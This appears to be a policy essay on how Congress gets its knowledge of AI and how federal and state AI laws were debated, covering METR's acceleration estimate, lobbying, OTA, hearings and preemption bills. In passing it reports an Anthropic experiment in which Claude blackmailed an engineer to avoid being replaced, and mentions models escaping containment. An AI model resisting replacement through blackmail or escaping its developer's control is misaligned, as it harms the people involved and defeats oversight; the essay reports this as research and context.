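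Unlike a prevented disaster, a data center is visible to residents. They already worry about their electricity bills and water, and they know which officials approved it. An official who blocks one can claim credit before the next election. Frontier model testing offers no such reward. A member of Congress could spend two years opposing data centers and please most voters who are angry about AI without supporting such testing or saying who should inspect the models.

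## Where do legislators get their knowledge of AI?

Members of Congress deciding who should inspect frontier models need facts that few people outside the companies can observe, and they usually get those facts secondhand. A company chooses what to publish, a lobbyist or visiting expert explains it, a staff member cuts it down to a page, and committee members question witnesses in turns of about five minutes. Even honest people can leave out the conditions under which a finding holds at any of these steps. In November 2026, one important estimate reached the newspapers with some of its conditions already missing.

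### What the companies know

The estimate came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. For about 11 weeks, ending in late October, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their caveat that they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

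KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* opened by saying that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It mentioned only several paragraphs later that the finding was about well-specified tasks, which have a clear test of success, such as fixing a program so that it runs correctly. Much valuable work has no such test. An aide who read just the opening could tell a senator that Anthropic's models were getting better at everything twice as fast, which METR, the research group, did not conclude.

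A lobbyist could also cite a much bigger number from the same investigation. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. People can misjudge their own productivity, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for computers to run experiments. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

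Congress cannot check the estimate, because much of the evidence is secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether the findings depended on the missing material. The cuts included an analysis of what might stop the speed-up, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Congress would want that analysis before deciding on Amodei's proposed waiting period, because a legal limit matters less if something else is about to slow the company down.

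Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. His argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to go public. Readers who have seen only the public version can't tell whether a given cut protected safety or Anthropic's lead.

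Companies' public reports are a poor substitute. METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August and found that the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Trying Anthropic's products would not have helped legislators much, because the models behind the acceleration were unreleased. Even public advances can be hard for legislators to notice. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025) pointed out that the year's progress was clearest in coding agents, which few policymakers could use.

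A British parliamentary committee is now trying to get the full METR report. On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused the committee's first request, again citing the risk of speeding up other developers. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that this was a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still share it in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

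Congressional committees can subpoena American companies rather than just ask them for information, and thezvi has urged them to do so. Committees also have experience with secrets, since the intelligence committees read classified material and the chairs of the tax committees can obtain individual tax returns. But in December 2022 the House tax committee voted to publish six years of Donald Trump's returns, so a company has some reason to doubt that a committee will keep its information secret.

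Confidential briefings would also divide Congress into members who had seen the evidence and members who had to trust them, and voters still wouldn't see the evidence. Congress could reduce that problem by requiring companies to publish the details after a delay. After a year, the information might have lost most of its value to competitors, and researchers could then check whether the companies and their evaluators had been right. Publication would come too late to inform any decision Congress had to make before then.

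### Lobbyists and fellows

Companies communicate with Congress mostly through lobbyists. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Meta and Google also lobby on many subjects other than AI. This money is separate from the super PACs' campaign spending, and much of it pays for people who know a subject well and have time to explain it.

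The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, supplying research, draft amendments and tactical advice so that these allies can get more done. If so, lobbying influences what members have time to work on more than what they believe. That still gives lobbyists a great deal of influence, because most bills in Congress die because nobody pushes them forward.

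Lobbyists probably mislead aides more often by leaving things out than by lying, since a lobbyist caught lying may not get another meeting. Nvidia has experts who can explain exactly what its chips do, but it also profits from selling them. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, told Transformer that the company's revenue strategy influences its view of the rules on chip sales. An aide could reasonably rely on Nvidia to explain how fast a chip is, but ask someone else whether China should be allowed to buy it.

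It is often hard to tell whether a lobbyist has pressured or persuaded a legislator. Ted Lieu said in 2023 that frontier models had him "freaked out", and called for regulation. In 2024, while IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz were lobbying against strict rules, he said he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. Jay Obernolte, who had spent months talking with IBM and its allies, called licensing "the wrong path". The lobbying may well have influenced both men. But Lieu's question was sensible, and he seems to have found an answer in July 2026, when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the Hugging Face breach.

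Fellowships bring technical knowledge into congressional offices. TechCongress places technologists with individual members, and the Horizon Fellowship sends specialists in emerging technology to Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. It also co-sponsors a network that takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. A fellow who has trained models can warn a member, before she introduces a bill, that the size of a training run is a poor guide to how the model will behave.

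Outsiders select and pay for many of these fellows, and critics complain of ties to the tech industry. Philanthropic funders have views too. Open Philanthropy, which has been a major funder of Horizon, has also funded much of the research on losing control of AI. Such ties don't prove that a fellow gives slanted advice, but a sincere fellow can still tell a member a lot about agents escaping sandboxes and nothing about wrongful arrests. Researchers could look for this by comparing the AI bills of offices that received a fellow with those of offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

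Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers the fellowships good on balance, especially when fellows stay in government. But he asks why Congress borrows this expertise when it could hire people itself. One obstacle is that Congress cannot match the salaries and stock that AI companies offer. Another is that few members are willing to ask voters for a larger congressional staff.

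### The office that Congress closed

Hammond says aides often come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no further direction. A House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff, some of whom answer mail or help constituents with federal agencies, and the aide who covers AI usually covers several other subjects. Aides can turn to the Congressional Research Service for background, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for audits of federal programs, and the Congressional Budget Office for the cost of a bill.

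Congress once had its own agency for studying technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. A committee chair would ask for a study, and a board of 12 legislators, six from each party, decided whether it should go ahead. OTA's staff gathered a panel of outside experts and interested groups, wrote a draft and sent it to reviewers. The final report usually described several policy options and their likely effects without recommending one. Once the board had approved the report, the committee received the full text and every member of Congress could read a summary. OTA also gave quick answers, but its major studies could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It produced about 750 reports in 23 years.

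A 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later, Congress barred most private employers from using them on job applicants. Others had campaigned for the law, but OTA had given both parties an account of the science that neither side in the dispute had written.

Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and the new House Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted Congress to cut its own budget too. OTA cost only $22 million a year, but it had few defenders outside the committees it served. Critics complained that its reports often arrived after the decisions they were meant to inform, and that universities and other agencies could do the work. Some Republicans had also distrusted OTA since the 1980s, when it cast doubt on President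 Reagan's plan for missile defense in space. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

GAO has taken over part of OTA's work. Its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, set up in 2019, has grown from 49 people to more than 100 and writes long assessments and short briefings. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing". It has no bipartisan board of legislators to choose its studies and vouch for them, and it belongs to an agency whose main job is auditing.

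OTA's last annual budget would be about $45 million in today's dollars, slightly less than Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves, who joined Kosar in 2018 in calling for a version of OTA to be rebuilt, thinks an equivalent would now cost close to $100 million a year. If Congress were considering a rule that would cost the industry $10 billion a year, the office could pay for itself by finding a way to make the rule 1 percent cheaper without weakening it. But Congress has not been generous with technical offices elsewhere in government. CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

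The arguments against creating a successor to OTA go beyond its cost. An 18-month study begun in June 2025 would come out this month, and much of it would have needed rewriting after the events of July. Party leaders now do much of the work that committees did in OTA's time, so reports for committee chairs might not reach the people who decide. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which had studied the question at Congress's request, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reviving OTA. An official office could also give too much authority to a disputed judgment, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is, which no board of legislators could settle.

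A technology office could keep up with AI better than the objection about speed suggests. Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. An American office could also update a short briefing every month and reserve long studies for questions that change slowly, such as who should be liable for an AI agent's actions.

Hiring more computer scientists would not be enough. Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, argues in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that the government already defers too much to technologists. His example is a task force on whether to provide AI researchers with shared computing power. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Only two paragraphs of their 104-page report dealt with the underlying problem, the economic barriers that keep newcomers out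 of AI. Mittelsteadt thinks the cost of computing was not a substantial barrier in most cases. That is debatable for frontier models, but the task force should have examined the question, and an economist would probably have insisted that it did. OTA's studies drew on economists and lawyers as well as scientists.

### What happens in the hearing room

Members of Congress learn about AI most visibly in committee hearings, where the choice of witnesses affects what they hear. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony by theme to identify the ideas about AI that participants shared.

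Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and at one point counts 10 industry representatives out of 16. But her appendix lists 21 witnesses, who are a more mixed group when sorted by her own labels.

| Background, by Leach's labels | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
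| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

The industry's share is therefore 38 percent, 52 percent or 62 percent, depending on who is counted. The higher figures include some of the companies' best-known critics. Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach labels as both academic and industry, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. William Saunders had left OpenAI and came to warn senators about the company. The absence of anyone from a trade union or consumer group is a more serious gap.

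Leach found that senators and industry witnesses shared three assumptions, one of which was that AI would bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company hoped to build tools that would one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems could not do so. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses" but did not repeat Altman's qualification.

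Another assumption was that nobody could stop AI. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Blumenthal said he did not think a pause would happen, though some experts who had testified wanted one. Participants also tended to assume that American companies' AI would carry American values, and that strict state control was a foreign idea. Rijul Gupta, who runs Deep Media, warned against copying China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's market-driven one.

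Leach is openly critical of the industry. She regards "AI" as partly a marketing term and writes that models only copy and predict, which is hard to maintain given AI's recent results in mathematics. She looked for ideas that served the industry and illustrates them with quotations she selected. She does not count how often participants voiced or challenged each assumption, so her study can't establish how dominant the assumptions were.

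The hearings also don't always support Leach's account of industry ideas passing to senators. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that the genie could not go back in the bottle, months before Dally used the same image at the third. She writes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider limiting the companies' power, but in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would have required licenses for advanced AI. Her example about cancer is better supported, because comparing the transcripts shows that the qualification was dropped.

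Warnings about AI can lose their qualifications too. At the June 2025 House hearing on competition with China, Representative Neal Dunn of Florida brought up an experiment in which Claude had blackmailed its developers, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Anthropic's researchers had invented a company, given the model emails revealing that an engineer was having an affair and was about to replace it, and deliberately left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. The result is evidence of what a model may do under pressure, but someone who hears only that Claude blackmailed its developers might think it happened in ordinary use.

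Transformer took the members' questions that day as a sign that they understood the technology. Some members had clearly prepared, but others repeated a witness's claims. Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, for example, told Mark Beall that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. A better sign of understanding would be a question that made a witness explain what evidence would change his mind.

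Members often use their few minutes to raise a new subject. At a House roundtable in April 2026, they asked about chatbots handling government data, fake pornography, military AI that might refuse lethal orders, and AI's energy use. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and added that the government should seriously fund safety research (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Atkinson's two statements are compatible, but an inexperienced legislator could remember only the one she preferred.

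### How many members take AGI seriously?

In January 2026 an independent analyst published a survey of what every member of Congress had said in public about AI. The analyst used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's statements, and another, GPT-4o, to score the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how worried they were about threats to humanity's existence, and how much they focused on competition with China. The survey cost about $300 to run.

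Claude found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, and they were not concentrated at either end of the political spectrum. The published list names 21, of whom 11 are Democrats or vote with them and ten are Republicans. The parties differed more on existential risk, where most of the highest scorers were Democrats. Ten of the 11 on the Democratic side of the list showed at least some concern about safety, compared with at most four of the ten Republicans. Members of both parties talked about China, but the most conservative members were more likely to discuss only China.

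The survey is a useful record of who was speaking about AI, but a weak measure of what members knew. A member may say nothing because she is still learning, or because her constituents care more about farm prices. The analyst checked the quotations and some of the scores, found at least one small error, and warned that the scores were noisy. The standard for taking AGI seriously was sometimes low. For example, the survey quotes Burlison only as saying that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone who had never heard of AGI could also believe. The survey also predates the July breach and the fall's arguments over slowing down, so its count would probably be higher now.

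The analyst noted that three of the members most worried about safety had technical training. Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies. All three are Democrats, so party might explain their concern just as well as training does. Obernolte, the Republican with a graduate degree in AI, opposed licensing in 2024. Technical training probably helps a member notice when a witness is exaggerating, but the member still has to judge how much risk to accept and who should pay for reducing it.

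### Misjudging the voters

Legislators can also be wrong about what their own voters want. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) reports on 3,765 politicians, most of them in state politics, who estimated their constituents' opinions on nine issues in 2012 and 2014. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans did so more than Democrats, even when judging the same district. One likely reason is that Republican citizens had been contacting politicians more often, especially politicians of their own party.

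In 2019 Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes published a similar study of about 100 senior staff members in Congress. The aides also misjudged constituents' opinions, and their estimates were more skewed if they relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information. They tended to assume that voters shared their own views. The sample was small. The correlation with interest groups doesn't prove that the groups caused the errors, because an aide who already thought the district was conservative might seek those groups out.

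Later research has given less support to the idea of a general conservative bias. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, a researcher described a large and persistent tendency among political elites to believe that the public shares their views, whatever those are. This tendency is hard to correct. In one experiment, officials who were encouraged not to assume that voters agreed with them became less likely to overestimate support for their own positions, but no better at identifying which side had the majority.

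No comparable study has tested legislators' beliefs about public opinion on AI. If politicians mostly project their own views, a Republican who opposes AI regulation will underestimate his voters' support for it, and a Democrat who favors licensing will assume her voters want it too. Letters from constituents could also mislead them. In a district of 600,000 adults whose views match the national figures, 390,000 would think the government has done too little to regulate AI and 48,000 would think it has done too much. If one in 2,000 of the first group and one in 100 of the second wrote to their representative, about 70% of the letters would oppose more regulation. Mail about data centers probably overstates opposition, because angry neighbors have more reason to write than people who don't mind.

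An office can correct this kind of error with a good poll of its district, but few have the money to commission one on AI. An aide's polling numbers are likely to come from groups that want something from her boss. A TechNet lobbyist can bring a poll that seems to show support for preemption, and an hour later Demand Progress can bring one that seems to show opposition. If the aide meets both groups and has time to compare the questions, she can see how both results might be true.

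## How well did Congress and the states debate their AI laws?

Congress has fought over preemption, the subject of those rival polls, for longer than any other AI question. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws and failed both times, and a bipartisan attempt in 2026 has not reached a floor vote. California debated two frontier AI bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first in September 2024 and signed the second, which was milder, a year later. The debates in Congress and California both left enough of a record to judge by the six tests.

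### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period" for AI in May 2024 (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). He modeled it on a 1998 law that temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access. He wanted it to limit burdensome new federal rules as well as state ones.

The House version restrained only the states, barring them for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems include software that screens tenants or job applicants, so the ban reached far beyond frontier AI. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, published the proposal as part of the Republican budget bill on Sunday, May 11, 2025, two days before his committee was due to vote.

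In committee, Jay Obernolte said nobody thought AI should be unregulated and nobody wanted the ban to last ten years. A shorter ban, or one paired with federal rules, would have suited those views better. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, pointed to California laws against harms that no clear federal law covered. Scott Peters, another California Democrat, accepted that some preemption might be right but objected to the ban's length. An amendment to remove the ban failed 24 to 29, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

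Thierer replied that existing consumer-protection and civil rights laws would still apply. That was a fair answer for many familiar harms, but it did not address duties that older laws never imposed, such as telling a government when a model escapes from a test.

House leaders made one real concession before the floor vote, exempting state laws that carry criminal penalties from the ban. A committee spokesperson said the change followed talks with consumer protection groups, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. But the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments the House may consider, blocked an attempt by Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to strike the ban, so the full House never voted on the ban separately.

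The hearing also came after the committee vote it should have informed. Thierer and three other witnesses argued about the ban before the subcommittee on May 21, a week after the full committee had approved the text and a day before the House passed the bill by 215 to 214, as MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill* reports.

The final version of the 1,037-page bill reached the floor at 10:40 p.m., about eight hours before the vote, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). That left about 28 seconds per page for a member who read all night. Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted in June that she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted no if she had. The bill passed by one vote, so her no vote would have defeated it.

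The leaders were only partly to blame for her ignorance. The committee had published the provision 11 days before the vote, and Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had raised it on the floor. But her party needed nearly every vote for tax cuts, which gave its members little reason to look for objections.

### How the Senate got to 99 to 1

Republicans were using a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. According to Inside Global Tech (2025), Obernolte had argued that the ban would protect $500 million the bill gave the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with AI. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz of Texas instead tied the ban to broadband grants, making states that enforced AI laws ineligible for a share of $500 million in new money.

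The amount at stake was much larger for a state that took the money. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a critical account, explains that a state accepting any of the new grants would also put its share of an existing $42.5 billion program at risk. Cruz's fact sheet did not mention this. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bill held the whole program hostage. Earlier wording might have done so, but the later text spared states that turned down the new money. The pressure would have been greatest in rural states. Montana's total broadband grant equaled 22 percent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York.

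State officials influenced the Senate more than they had the House. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's office. Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also held an online discussion with their states' attorneys general.

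Blackburn worried that the ban would undo state laws protecting children and performers, such as Tennessee's law against unauthorized AI copies of a person's voice. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety, child abuse images, and people's names and likenesses. But the exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, warned that this condition could defeat the exemptions. A law requiring age checks for chatbot users, for example, might protect children but still fail in court because it was costly to follow.

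Cantwell attacked the deal on similar grounds, saying it did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. By the end of Monday, June 30, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and was sponsoring an amendment to remove the ban altogether. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning (EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025)).

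The exchange over Blackburn's exemptions was the best deliberation in the episode. Over about two days, she raised an objection, Cruz changed the text to address it, critics showed that the change did not work, and she changed her position.

The final count greatly overstates how many senators anyone had persuaded. Republicans held 53 seats, so Democrats needed only four Republican votes to remove the ban. Once the ban was sure to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it in a recorded vote, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban had been the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and the companies kept pursuing it after the vote.

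### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025 David Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. That was a natural choice, since most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has gone through that bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Some versions of the proposal would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, which the summer's ban had not included.

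Lawmakers on the defense committees of both chambers resisted the provision. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in" (Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)). The negotiations were mostly private, so voters could see who won but not which objections mattered.

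Nine days later President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one revived the idea of using broadband money as leverage, by denying states with "onerous" AI laws access to part of the same program. It also directed officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. The White House had evidently taken Blackburn's objection into account, even though she had lost interest in the compromise it produced.

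According to the order, a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models "to produce false results". The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. A cautious lender might adjust a model's accurate predictions in response, but the law contained no instruction to do that.

### One national rule or many state ones?

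Companies sell the same frontier model everywhere because they can't easily train a separate version for each state, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for people who can't vote there. Small companies also spend a larger share of their income than large ones do on lawyers to track every state's laws.

The federal government can also do things that a state cannot, as Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Illinois will require frontier companies to hire auditors, but its law gives no agency explicit power to define a good audit. Because the companies choose and pay the auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. The Commerce Department could license auditors and revoke their licenses.

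The simplest argument for the states is that they acted and Congress did not. In June 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned that the ban would remove state rules without replacing them. States can also test rules that other states and Congress can then adopt. Bullock notes that the main federal draft of 2026 copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California.

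Supporters of preemption rarely showed that state laws conflicted. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 proposals, but a law on fake pornography and one on hiring software both add to that count without conflicting. California's frontier AI law gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York's and Illinois's give them 72 hours. A company that always reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, although it still has to check three definitions of an incident.

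Opponents barely addressed the objection to one state governing the rest in 2025. They mostly replied that Congress had failed to regulate social media and would fail again. That is a good reason to distrust promises of future federal rules, but it doesn't justify letting California set rules for Texas.

### The drafts of 2026

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan responded to the complaint that preemption would leave a regulatory vacuum. Their draft Great American AI Act combined preemption with federal duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years instead of ten. The main federal duties would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors published the full text and asked for comments before introducing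 a bill.

The House Democrats' commission on AI announced its opposition within hours, which left little time to weigh the text, though its members may already have known the outline. Industry, civil society and labor groups also objected (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)).

Bullock took longer and reached a more useful verdict. He called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override too many state laws. He worried most about losing the stronger laws that states would otherwise pass over the next three years. It was also unclear which state laws the draft would override. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said it preserved states' ability to protect children. Bullock thought it would almost certainly override a Texas ban on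 developing AI to produce child abuse images, because that law regulates what developers build. Courts might also judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could do.

Bullock suggested limiting preemption to the subjects that the federal rules would cover. The sponsors did roughly that in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes Peters, one of the sponsors, crediting "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for the improvement. His account fits the timing and content of the change. But the new bill still gave whistleblowers no way to report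 violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

Argument explains less of the next change. In November Trahan revised the bill to let states exceed the federal minimum. Critics had asked for this since June, when the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. Trahan made the revision 16 days after Democrats won both chambers, which meant they no longer needed to offer Republicans as much. The summer's incidents had also strengthened her position, so both bargaining power and evidence had changed since June.

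### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a few congressional offices. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

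Critics compared the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and Commerce could not set standards for them. A judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

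There is a legitimate reason to limit the government's power to stop a model. June's export controls on Anthropic's models came with no clear procedure for contesting them. Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that someone who cares about safety might weaken emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. He still thought a new bill in October should have gone further than one from July.

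Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied point by point. He said the company would rewrite the section on preemption to give states a larger role, including in setting standards for evaluators. He defended a "meaningful standard" for courts on the government's power to block a model, but agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody used the power. thezvi quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and objected that an event like the July breach of Hugging Face would not trigger anything under the draft. Cimino had said that companies would have to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. So the draft would probably have required a report of the breach, but would not have allowed the government to block the model.

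The two sides also disagreed about what the bill meant. Cimino said it left the government's export controls and national security powers in place. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reported that it would bar any other federal agency or official from halting a model independently. Those accounts are hard to reconcile, and a published draft with an official summary would have exposed the conflict earlier. Lobbyists often share drafts privately, but Anthropic promised the revision only after a leak had let outsiders read the bill.

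### Scoring the federal debate

In the table below, an episode scores 0 for a test it failed, 1 for one it partly met and 2 for one it largely met. The scores are judgments, and another reader could reasonably change several of them by a point. Anthropic's draft has no column because Congress has not debated it.

| Test | House ban, May 2025 | Senate ban, June–July 2025 | Defense bill and order, late 2025 | House drafts, June–November 2026 |
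|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate shared facts | 0: Greene did not know what she was voting for | 1: Cruz's fact sheet left out the larger broadband risk, but opponents publicized it | 0: Negotiators worked from private texts | 1: Sponsors published everything, but readers disputed which state laws would survive |
| Real alternatives considered | 0: Leaders allowed no separate floor vote | 1: Senators weighed ten years, five years and no ban, but no federal rules | 1: Some versions included federal standards | 2: Sponsors tried several kinds of preemption and oversight |
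| Objections answered | 1: Leaders exempted criminal laws but left the vacuum | 1: Cruz tried to protect child-safety laws, with faulty wording | 1: The order's planned bill would spare child-safety laws | 1: Sponsors narrowed preemption but neglected whistleblowers |
| Affected interests heard | 0: The hearing followed the committee vote, and no state officials testified | 2: Governors and attorneys general influenced the result | 0: Officials and companies did most of the bargaining | 2: Sponsors invited comments and used some |
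| Freedom to change position | 0: Nearly all Republicans voted with their leaders | 1: Blackburn gave reasons for switching, while most others followed the count | 1: Some Republicans resisted their leaders | 2: Members of both parties made concessions |
| Decisions open to revision | 0: The ban had no review for ten years | 2: Congress stayed free to try again | 1: A later president can revoke the order | 2: The June draft expired after three years and required yearly advice on definitions |

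The 2026 drafts score best, but no one has yet had to cast a difficult vote on them, and sponsors can allow long comment periods when no deadline is near.

### What SB 1047 would have done

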